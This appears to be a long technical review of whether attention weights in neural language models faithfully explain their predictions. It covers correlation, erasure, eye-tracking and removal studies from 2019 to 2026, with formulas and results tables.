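"Dull" has the highest weight and the largest effect, so the top-input reading is correct here. The ranking reading is wrong, because erasing "film" changes the score more than erasing "predictable". "Film" is neutral and had been diluting the complaint, while "predictable" was close to the average of the other two words, so erasing it changes the score less. The size reading is also wrong, because "dull" has twice the weight of "predictable" but about five times the effect.

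Evidence against one reading may not count against a weaker one. A rank correlation over a review of 179 words depends heavily on the order of the many faint words, so it can be low even when the darkest word is the most influential. Wang and colleagues' statement that darker words are more important is a claim about ranking. Most readers of a heatmap probably want only the top few words, although shading in proportion to the weights suggests that the sizes of the weights also matter.

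### Three steps from weight to influence

All three readings rest on the same chain of reasoning, which has three steps:

1. A larger weight means a larger contribution to the attention layer's output.
2. The vector at a position stands for the word at that position.
3. A larger contribution to the layer's output means a larger effect on the prediction.

The layer multiplies each value vector by its weight, so doubling the weight doubles the product, and a weight of zero removes the vector. But weights alone reliably compare the contributions of two different words only if their value vectors have similar lengths, which a heatmap does not show. This condition may seem safe to assume in the early classifiers, because many of them used an LSTM, a recurrent network whose output entries all lie between −1 and 1.

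Treating the weight on a position as the weight on its word seems natural because the encoder produces one vector per word, in the order of the text, and starts from that word's own embedding. Software can highlight each word by its weight without any further decision. In a model with no encoder, treating the two as the same is correct by construction. In a model with an encoder, it is an approximation whose accuracy depends on how much the encoder mixes the words.

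A vector that makes up more of the weighted sum does not always have more effect on the prediction, even in a classifier whose output layer receives only that sum. In the example above, "predictable" contributes −0.6 to the score of −2.4 and "film" contributes nothing, yet erasing "film" has the larger effect. It is natural to assume otherwise for such a classifier, because all the information about the text passes through the sum. In some models, information can also reach the output by a second route, like the one Rocktäschel and colleagues warned about.

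Training gives another reason to believe the whole chain. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) stress that the model learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so the weights are not arbitrary. But training rewards low error over a whole collection of texts and has no term that makes the weights match influence in any one text. It therefore does not guarantee that a highly weighted word helps in a given text, although high weights on unhelpful words would seem wasteful.

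Heatmaps produced by any method also require what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They say that heatmaps can be faithful under certain circumstances if this holds, but they do not endorse the assumption. In "not good", the effect of each word depends on the other, and a heatmap can't show this dependence because it gives each word a single number.

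The common tests cover different parts of the chain. Erasure does not test whether a vector represents its word, while leave-one-out tests all three steps together.

### Which uses depend on the assumption

Bibal and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which explain a particular decision, from global ones, which explain the model's behaviour as a whole. They note that the debate about attention is mainly about local explanations. The early uses of attention depend on the assumption to different degrees.

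| Use | Reading needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | Top input, for that text | All three |
| Finding the cause of an error | Top input, for that output | All three, unless the user tests the weight by changing it |
| Learning about a collection of texts | Top input, on average | All three, on average |
| Aligning output words with input words | None | Only that a vector stands for its word |
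| Describing an attention head | None | None |

Explaining a single decision is the most demanding use because errors can't be averaged out over many examples. If a review site shows a user why it classified one review as negative, and the word it highlighted most darkly had little effect, the explanation is wrong for that user even if the method works for most other reviews. Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues all made claims of this kind.

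Occasional failures matter less in a collection of texts, such as Habernal and colleagues' debates, as long as the irrelevant words differ from text to text.

An alignment can be correct even if the highest-weighted inputs don't matter most. But the vector at "Area" has to represent that word, or the match with "zone" would be a coincidence of position. Clark and colleagues' finding about verbs and their direct objects depends on even less, because it would still be true if the attention head had no effect on BERT's output.

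### The evidence first offered

Early papers supported the assumption with selected examples, gains in accuracy and agreement with human judgement. According to Brauwers and Frasincar, researchers often evaluate attention models by inspecting the weights by hand.

An example persuades because the reader already knows which words ought to matter. When the darkest shading falls on "waste" in a scathing film review, the reader would have chosen the same word, which seems to confirm that the model works the same way. Jain and Wallace warn against building "just-so stories" on such weights. A single heatmap whose darkest word is irrelevant can refute the general claim that the darkest word is the most influential, but supporting that claim would take a random sample of texts and a separate measurement of influence for each.

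Some researchers had described attention as "inherently interpretable". Jacovi and Goldberg treat that description, for any model, as a claim that needs the same tests as an explanation added after training.

High accuracy doesn't necessarily show that a model's learned attention weights matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter compared ordinary attention models with classifiers trained with equal, fixed weights. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of detected cases that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and has a maximum of 1. F1 was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights for separating business news from world news, 0.879 and 0.902 for film reviews, and 0.706 and 0.775 for detecting diabetes in hospital notes. They dropped the news tasks from their further tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

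Even when attention improves performance a lot, as in Hermann and colleagues' question answering, the weights might help mainly by suppressing hundreds of irrelevant words. The order among the ten highest-weighted words might still be close to arbitrary.

### Comparisons with human readers

Several studies replaced the researcher's own judgment with data collected systematically from people. In an early example, a physician rated explanations from the medical coding model CAML. Other studies recorded where people look while they read.

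Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 23 native English speakers as they read film plots and answered questions. The study also used three kinds of model, which were LSTMs, convolutional networks (CNNs, which combine neighbouring words) and XLNet, a transformer. The 32 texts were about 200 to 250 words long. Most of the LSTMs and CNNs had failed on 16 of them and succeeded on the other 16.

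Sood and colleagues turned the gaze data into a distribution by dividing the count for each word by the total for the text. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution H and the model's attention weights M:

D(H ‖ M) = Σ H(x) log (H(x) / M(x))

The sum runs over the words x, and the result is zero when the two distributions are identical. They had nine trained versions of each kind of model and correlated the divergence for each text with the number of versions that answered correctly. A negative correlation means the models did better on texts where their weights were more like human gaze.

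| Model | Accuracy on validation questions | Correlation between divergence and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

The most accurate model showed no significant relationship, and its weights were significantly less similar to human gaze than the LSTM's. Sood and colleagues conclude that similarity to human attention does not guarantee the best performance, and that researchers should not force it on every type of model.

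The correlations should be read with some caution. The selection of texts favours a strong result for the LSTM and the CNN, because it combines texts that most versions of these models failed on with texts that most answered correctly. XLNet's result is hard to interpret because its versions answered nearly everything correctly, which left little variation for the divergence to correlate with.

Sood and colleagues also had to choose which weights to compare. The LSTM and CNN models have attention over words and over sentences, but the sentence layer gave almost all its weight to one sentence, so they compared only the word weights. For XLNet, they used the last layer and took the largest value in each token's set of weights. Gaze is an imperfect measure too, because people look longer at rare or difficult words, whether or not those words help answer the question.

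*Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022), an eye-tracking study of sentiment classification, measured overlap more directly. It reports that, with a window of four words, attention and readers focused on about 50% of the same words in one collection and about 40% in another. Both figures were higher than attention's overlap with randomly chosen words. Bibal and colleagues' list of evaluations that involve people also includes a 2020 study by Sen and colleagues on text classification with recurrent networks.

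These comparisons test whether attention weights match the words people look at or would select, so they can show that the weights are plausible. They are no evidence of faithfulness, because none of them measures how much a word influences the model's output. A faithful heatmap for the earlier classifier, which relied on "film" by mistake, would agree poorly with human readers. High agreement would be evidence of faithfulness only if we already knew that the model used the same words as people do, which is what the heatmap was supposed to show.

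#### Whether heatmaps improve trust

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether people understand a model better after seeing explanations. They randomly assigned 180 participants with no background in the field to nine groups. Everyone saw images of birds with the model's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps, made with a different method for each group, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation.

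Afterwards, the participants predicted whether the model would classify further images correctly. Justified positive trust is the percentage of correctly classified images that a participant expected the model to get right. Justified negative trust is the percentage of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on either measure.

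Two of the three alternatives to heatmaps did significantly better. One identifies the concepts that mattered, such as stripes for a zebra, and the other shows what change to the image would have led to a different answer. Participants rated the usefulness of the five kinds of heatmap between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, and that of the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

Despite its title, the study tests saliency maps rather than attention weights. Akula and Zhu call these maps "attention", but the maps estimate the importance of each part of an image by other means, including gradients and relevance propagation. The model, VGG-16, is a convolutional image classifier. The result is a reason for caution about showing heatmaps to non-experts. It applies at least as much to the methods researchers recommend as replacements for attention, and it may not apply to text.

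### Whether a plausible explanation is enough

One defence of attention weights is that even if they are unfaithful, this does not always matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter base this defence partly on Riedl's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019). Riedl writes that when people explain their own actions, they do not know which neural activity led to the decision. They invent a story that plausibly justifies what they did, and others accept it knowing that it is not an exact account. Riedl proposes that machines could give non-experts similar rationales, and cites experiments in which human-like rationales increased trust and comfort.

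Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, a second heatmap that fits the same prediction does not discredit the first. In their view, attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation", and the proper test is to ask people. They do not extend this defence to faithfulness, and they say researchers who want one true account of how a model connects inputs to outputs should be cautious about attention.

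Riedl's paper supports this defence less than it seems to. Riedl says that non-experts mostly want a remedy when a system fails, and that the first step is to learn the cause, such as a faulty sensor or a biased dataset. An explanation that gets the cause wrong would lead them to the wrong remedy. Riedl also describes visual explanations as highlighting the parts of the input that "contributed most to the output", which requires them to be faithful. The argument about invented stories concerns explanations in words, and Riedl leaves open how incorrect ones affect trust.

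*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) raises a sharper objection, calling the pursuit of plausibility in AI an ethical issue. People use explanations to learn, to check someone's understanding, to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. The paper treats plausibility as an aim of the person who explains, not a property of the explanation. The objection is strongest when users take the heatmap for the model's real reasons. A plausible heatmap may be enough if a reader uses its darkest words only to find the relevant passage in a long document and then judges that passage independently.

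*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still repeats the phrase about "an explanation" to defend using attention scores over the sentences of a legal case. This wording addresses the objection that other weights could have led to the same prediction, but it does not establish that the highest-weighted sentences influenced that prediction. The paper tests their influence separately, by removing those sentences and checking whether the model's predictions change.

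### Why not measure influence directly?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) ask why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. In many of the papers they reviewed, the goal was to find the input words most relevant to a prediction. The papers often did not name the intended user, who was typically a developer trying to understand or improve the model. A developer needs faithfulness more than plausibility, since the model may not work the way people expect. Input saliency methods, which include gradient scores, relevance propagation and the removal of words, are designed to meet this need.

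Bastings and Filippova mainly argue that saliency methods cover more of the model than attention weights do. Saliency methods typically follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradient scores, because if gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, researchers could use them in the first place.

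They distinguish between sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed, and saliency, which is the effect of the actual word. The plain gradient measures sensitivity, and it can mislead when the model is very confident. If a classifier is 99.9% sure that a review is negative, a slight change to "waste" may hardly affect the output, so the gradient is close to zero even though the word was a strong reason. Integrated gradients, one of the methods they discuss, deals with this by starting from a neutral baseline b, such as vectors of zeros, and moving to the real input x in m small steps:

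saliency of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵢ f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

Here f is the model's output for the chosen class, ∇ᵢ is its gradient with respect to word i's embedding, and k runs from 1 to m. The average includes points where the output had not yet settled on a class, so it can reflect a word's influence even if that word's gradient has vanished at the last point.

The usual defence of attention weights is that they are convenient, because the model computes them anyway. Bastings and Filippova answer that a gradient takes one line of code in a standard framework and one backward pass in addition to the forward pass. Removing words one at a time takes more computation, because a text of n words needs n + 1 runs of the model, or 180 for a film review of 179 words.

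In translation, where the case for attention is otherwise strongest, Ding, Xu and Koehn found in 2019 that saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did.

Bastings and Filippova limit their conclusion to the goal and user they describe. They consider it fully justified to study what attention heads do, and they accept that attention may help other users. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with attention weights learned from human annotations than with random or ordinary ones.

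The alternatives also have weaknesses. Removing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the text is odd and not because the word was important. Chaszczewicz cites a study by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation between a range of these methods. Chaszczewicz also cites image tests in which many saliency maps looked much the same after researchers had trained the model on random labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

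These problems weaken any claim that one saliency method gives the correct ranking, but a leave-one-out score still has a definite meaning in terms of the output. An attention weight has no such meaning, so only experiments can establish its connection with influence. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the debate.

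## Whether the highest-weighted inputs have the largest effect

Two studies from 2019 tested the assumption directly. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of influence and found only weak correlations in models with a recurrent encoder. Serrano and Smith erased attention weights. They found that the highest-weighted item usually had more effect than a random one, but other rankings were better at finding the items an answer depended on. Later work covers other tasks and measures of influence and, most recently, large language models.

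### Correlation with gradient and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace trained models for 12 tasks. In seven, the model sorts texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, posts about hockey and baseball, or hospital notes with and without a diagnosis of diabetes. Four are question-answering tasks, one with CNN news stories and three with short artificial stories from the bAbI collection. The last uses SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may entail or contradict the second.

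For every test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient score and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which checks for every pair of words whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In "dull predictable film", the weights were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and erasing each word in turn changed the score by 0.90, 0.17 and 0.27. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs of words and disagree on "predictable" and "film", so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

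Changing a word's embedding can also shift all the attention weights. Jain and Wallace's gradient score excludes this effect because it holds the weights at the values shown in the heatmap. Leave-one-out scores include it, because the model runs again with the word removed, and they gave similar results.

The table shows mean correlations for six of the tasks. The averaging models have no recurrent network and transform each word's embedding separately before taking the weighted average. The table gives a range where the mean differed between classes.

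| Task | Average words | Recurrent encoder, gradient | Averaging model, gradient | Recurrent encoder, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI questions that need two facts | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
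| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all 12 tasks, the mean correlation with gradient scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the recurrent encoder and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging models. With leave-one-out scores, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 for the recurrent encoder. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on just over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half expected by chance. The correlation was statistically significant in nearly every IMDB review, but it was weak.

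The averaging models' results are better partly because of how the measures are calculated. In these models, a word affects the output only through its own vector, so its gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a factor specific to the word. The leave-one-out change contains the weight in the same way, so some agreement is built in. The averaging models were also markedly worse at answering questions, so the 0.84 for bAbI comes from a model that did the task badly.

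#### What a rank correlation can miss

A review of 179 words has 15,931 pairs of words, and Kendall's τ counts them all equally. If attention ranked the ten most influential words first, in the right order, and the other 169 at random, the expected τ would be only 0.11. But a ranking that was perfect except for putting the most influential word last would have a τ of 0.98. A mean τ of 0.37 is therefore weak evidence about how influential the darkest words in a heatmap are.

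Jain and Wallace suggest that attention agrees better with influence in the diabetes notes because a few words reliably signal the disease. But the mean correlation (τ) was lower for notes with the diagnosis (0.38) than for notes without it (0.47). A few decisive words barely affect τ in a text of nearly 2,000 words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise, but they doubt that noise explains the result. Irrelevant words would also affect gradient and leave-one-out scores, yet the agreement between those two was on average 0.2 to 0.25 higher than attention's agreement with either. The one exception was SNLI, for leave-one-out. So the lower-weighted words do have a fairly consistent order of influence, which attention largely fails to capture. This is good evidence against reading a heatmap as a ranking of words by influence. It doesn't settle whether the highest-weighted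 words have the most influence, and Jain and Wallace concede that attention might agree well with influence for the top few words.

### Disagreement between measures of influence

A low correlation counts against attention only if the measure of influence is reliable. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), which extends a 2021 workshop paper, compares attention with five newer measures and those measures with one another. The five are integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a neutral reference input. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate a method that divides the credit for an output among the words.

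They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and a recurrent model like Jain and Wallace's. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout to combine the weights of all layers. This method estimates how much of each input token reaches the final vector by following the attention weights from layer to layer. The results for IMDB reviews show how much the comparison depends on the model.

| Pair of methods | Mean τ, recurrent model | Mean τ, DistilBERT |
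|---|---|---|
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |

In the recurrent model, the other methods largely agree and attention is the outlier, which supports Jain and Wallace's conclusion for the kind of model they tested. In DistilBERT, hardly any methods agree, and attention is closer to DeepLIFT than integrated gradients is. Two versions of SHAP have a correlation of only 0.11. A low correlation with any one of these measures is therefore not evidence against attention in particular. The methods also disagree in the recurrent model on tasks with two texts. On SNLI, attention has a correlation of 0.32 with DeepLIFT, and LIME has a correlation of 0.17 with it.

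Neely and colleagues also print heatmaps for one sentence. Nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically", although the average τ between them is 0.01. They conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation, since there may be no single ideal ranking. They suggest trying several methods instead and having people check whether the explanations match human intuition. That would test whether the explanations are plausible, but not whether they are faithful. Intervening on the model's attention weights avoids having to choose another explanation method as the standard.

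### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith used one collection of questions sorted by topic, from Yahoo Answers, and three collections of reviews sorted by rating, from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. They trained 24 models, half with the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues and half with a single attention layer over all the words. Within each design, they compared recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders, which combine only neighbouring items, and no encoder. They erased weights only in the last attention layer, which weights sentences in the hierarchical models and words in the others.

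#### Removing one item

The first test compares the item with the highest weight to another item chosen at random. Serrano and Smith erased each in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. In the vast majority of texts, the top item had the larger effect. In most of the exceptions, the two items had similar weights and similar effects. But even when the top item's weight was higher by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

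They then counted decision flips. These are the results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders.

| Collection | Only erasing the top item changes the answer | Erasing the random item changes the answer | Neither changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7% | about 2% | 89.6% |
| IMDB | 12.2% | about 4% | 84.2% |
| Amazon | 7.6% | about 5% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 8.9% | about 3% | 87.7% |

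The top sentence is clearly more likely than a random one to be decisive, but in well over four fifths of texts neither is. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because the texts are short, averaging 4 to 16 sentences. One likely reason is that a text may make the same point several times, in which case no ranking could find a single decisive sentence. The high figures in the last column are therefore not in themselves evidence that attention failed.

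#### Removing items until the answer changes

To deal with repeated evidence, Serrano and Smith erased items one after another, starting at the top of a ranking, until the answer changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ideally, they would have compared attention with the smallest set of items that changes the answer, but finding it means trying every possible subset, and a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ of them. They compared four rankings instead:

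- a random order
- attention weight, from highest to lowest
- the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the attention weight

The gradient here measures how much the answer's probability would rise if an item had slightly more weight. It does not measure how much weight the item already has.

The attention ranking often did better than a random order, but much worse than the gradient ranking. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to change the answer in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In ten of these models, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of all test texts. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

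Part of the gradient's advantage probably comes from its sign. A sentence that is evidence against the model's answer can have a high attention weight, and erasing it raises the probability of that answer. The gradient ranking puts such a sentence near the bottom. Attention weights have no sign, so they can't distinguish evidence against the answer from evidence for it.

In their appendix, they also erased only the top-ranked item from each ranking. Attention's top item changed the answer more often than the gradient's in 14 of the 24 models. The gradient is better at finding a set of items that together support the answer, while attention is often at least as good at finding a single decisive one. The top item ranked by the product of the two changed the answer more often than attention's in all 24 models, so the item with the highest attention weight is still not the best available guess.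 These results fit the top-input reading better than the ranking reading, a possibility Jain and Wallace had conceded.

In some models, every ranking required removing many items before the answer changed. For several combinations of model and ranking, at least half of the texts lost all or nearly all of their items first. These figures are hard to interpret because a weighted average of the last few items, even after rescaling, may be unlike anything the model processed in training. They do show that the few darkest words in a heatmap were often unnecessary for the answer.

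#### Models without an encoder

In the eight models without an encoder, answers flipped after far fewer removals than in the models with recurrent encoders. Attention was about as good as the gradient or better for choosing what to remove, though the product of the two still often needed fewer removals. Models with convolutional encoders fell in between, at least among those with a single attention layer over words. Serrano and Smith suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words across many vectors, so that no small group of vectors is indispensable.

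Some of the contrast seems to arise because these models' decisions were fragile in general, since random removal also flipped their answers sooner. They were less accurate too, scoring 50.2% on Amazon reviews against 56.6% for the recurrent model with the same single attention layer. Still, the result agrees with what Jain and Wallace found for their averaging models, and two different tests point to the encoder as a major source of the mismatch.

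### Tasks with one text and tasks with two

Most of this evidence comes from text classification. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that the findings do not carry over to tasks where the query comes from a second text, as in question answering, or from the part of the output already produced, as in translation. They replaced the learned weights with equal ones, either in both training and testing or only in testing. The table gives BLEU scores for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

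| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
| Questions about CNN stories | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| English–German translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 |

The large contrast for SNLI follows from the design of the model. According to the published equations, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's vectors. The second sentence affects the output only through the query, which determines the weights. With equal weights, the classifier gets no information about the second sentence, and 33.9% is roughly what guessing among three labels would give. Rocktäschel and colleagues' model did well on this task even without attention, because the second sentence had another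 route to the output. The table therefore shows that this design depends on its learned weights as a whole, but not that the highest-weighted word has the largest effect.

Vashishth and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's test, which compares the effect of erasing the highest-weighted item with that of erasing a random one. In tasks with a single text, erasing the highest-weighted item made little difference, even when its weight was much higher than the random item's. In the two-text and translation tasks, it changed the output substantially. This result can hold even though Jain and Wallace's correlations for questions about CNN stories were among their lowest. If one name in a story of 761 words decides the answer and receives the highest weight, the highest-weighted input does have the largest effect, while the ranking of the other 760 words keeps τ low.

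They explain the single-text result by saying that attention there works as a gate in a neural network does, letting some signals through and reducing others. The learned query is the same for every text, so each word's score depends only on its own vector. They conclude that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This does not follow from the comparison, because a gate that shuts out a word's vector can have a large effect on the output. The small losses of accuracy under equal weights support their view better.

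The researchers also asked annotators whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, annotators said they were in 84% of film reviews and 98.5% of bAbI questions. When the researchers shuffled the weights at random, the model's predictions were still correct for 84% of the reviews, but for only 24% of the questions. A review's heatmap can evidently look sensible even when the predictions hardly depend on the weights it shows.

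### Removal tests on large language models

In tests from 2025 and 2026, ordinary attention weights ranked last or close to last among the methods compared, even though the models and tasks were very different from those of 2019. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the earlier studies mostly concerned encoder models that classify texts. Current language models generate text one token at a time and have hundreds of attention heads.

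Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek). In each layer and head, they scored each token by the average attention weight it received from its own and later positions. They then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured the rise in perplexity, which increases as a model's next-token predictions get worse. The more important the removed tokens are, the more perplexity should rise.

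They compared attention with three measures that add information about the value vectors. The first multiplies the weight by the length of the value vector. The second also divides by the length of the layer's output. The third, the contribution weight, also takes direction into account:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

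The cosine is negative if a token's vector points against the output. Contribution weights did best for every model and removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. The order was the same in accuracy tests with Llama on question-answering and reasoning tasks. Among tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution, and weight and direction together explained 83%.

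The removal test is rather well suited to contribution weights, the measure that did best on it. A contribution weight is a token's share of the layer's output, and setting value vectors to zero without rescaling removes exactly that share. The gap between the measures might be smaller in a test that replaced whole words in the input. The finding that raw attention ranks low is more secure, because even the simplest correction for length did better than raw attention.

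Cunningham and Muça Cirone left attention sinks out of their main comparison. A sink is a position, often the first token, that draws a large weight but contributes little content. Sinks do affect the model, since Llama's perplexity rose steadily as the first token's value vector shrank. But a sink's large weight in a heatmap would not explain any particular answer. Anyone who displays raw weights from a model with sinks first has to decide how to handle those tokens.

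#### Predicting the effect of deleting a sentence

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether one can explain a closed model by examining an open one. They deleted single sentences from 3,270 prompts with yes-or-no questions and recorded how the odds of the answers changed. Attention patterns were very similar across five open models, with a median r² of 0.90. (The r² is the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another explains.) But one model's attention explained almost none of the variation in another's responses to deletion, with a median r² between 0.003 and 0.005, depending on how the researchers combined attention across heads and layers. One model's responses to deletion predicted another's much better, with a median r² of 0.40.

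These figures may make attention look worse than it is. The change in the odds can be positive or negative, depending on which answer the sentence favours, and a weight that is never negative cannot predict its direction. A comparison with the size of the effect alone would have been fairer, although the size of the change inside the network, which is also never negative, had a median r² of only 0.065. The tests also relate one model's attention to another model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about whether attention explains its own model. But they do rule out treating similar heatmaps from several models as confirmation that the highlighted sentences matter.

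#### Unnatural inputs and unequal removals

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address the unnatural inputs that deletion can produce by training their model, Steerling-8B, to reconstruct randomly masked tokens. The model therefore treats a masked position as a familiar input that means "no information here", which makes masking a token a more natural way to test its influence. This does not help with models trained in the usual way, including all the others above.

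Comparisons between methods can also be unfair because methods distribute their scores differently. One may give nearly all its score to three tokens while another spreads it over fifty. If a test blurs each token according to its score, the two methods leave the model with different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. It also introduces a method that combines gradients with attention, much like the product ranking that worked best for Serrano and Smith.

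### Questions with a known source

An alternative to deleting words is to build cases where the source of the answer is known in advance. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave models passages that contradict what the models had learned in training. One passage places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that word.

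The researchers who developed MechLight tested it and three other methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the other methods were integrated gradients and ablation, which replaces one token at a time with a blank. The third displays the attention weights of one head in the last layer. MechLight also displays the weights of a single head, but it searches all the layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over a rival answer.

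Each method's score is the reciprocal of the answer word's rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. With one conflicting passage, the median score was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for ablation, while the last-layer head had a mean score of 0.147. With two conflicting passages, the average scores were 0.526 for MechLight, 0.436 for integrated gradients and 0.162 for the last-layer head.

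Another test measured how well the highlights reveal whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. With a conflicting passage, ablation removed about 20% of the uncertainty and MechLight about 17%. Integrated gradients and last-layer attention each removed only about 9%. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the latter two had scored well on standard deletion tests of faithfulness. A good result on a deletion test evidently doesn't guarantee that a heatmap will show users where an answer came from.

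Knowing the source of the answer is an advantage, but the ranking test still assumes that the answer word should come first, and a model might depend just as much on the club's name in the passage. MechLight also uses information that the other methods lack. It requires the rival answer, and it selects its head differently for answers from the passage and answers from memory, which may make the two easier to tell apart.

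The best and worst methods for locating the answer both display attention weights and differ only in which head they use. The right head can apparently locate an answer better than integrated gradients can, but choosing it first requires an estimate of how much each head affects the answer, which attention weights do not provide.

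## Whether different weights would have given a different prediction

Jain and Wallace base their case on the weak correlation of attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and on heatmaps that the model did not produce. If a model calls a film review negative because it gave a high weight to "waste", moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, they argue, the altered heatmap explains it equally well, and it is hard to maintain that the original weights were the reason for the prediction.

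Jain and Wallace give the example of a review that contains the complaint "what a waste of time". They constructed other attention weights that emphasize "was" instead of "waste", and the model's output stayed at 0.01. They write that the two words cannot both be responsible for it.

### Shuffled weights and a search for distant ones

Jain and Wallace ran two experiments of this kind. In both, they kept the encoder's vectors and the output layer as they were and changed only the attention weights.

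For the shuffling experiment, they randomly reassigned each text's weights among its words and computed the new output. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median change, using total variation distance as they had for the leave-one-out scores. The median change was 0.006 for the "waste" review. It was also small for many other texts, even when one word had originally had a large share of the weight.

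In the other experiment, they searched for weights as far as possible from the originals that kept the output nearly the same. The output could move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers and small changes in their probabilities add up. An optimisation program looked for several alternatives at once, and Jain and Wallace recorded the most distant one that stayed within the limit. They measured how far apart two sets of weights, α and β, were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

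JSD(α, β) = ½ D(α ‖ m) + ½ D(β ‖ m), where m = (α + β) / 2

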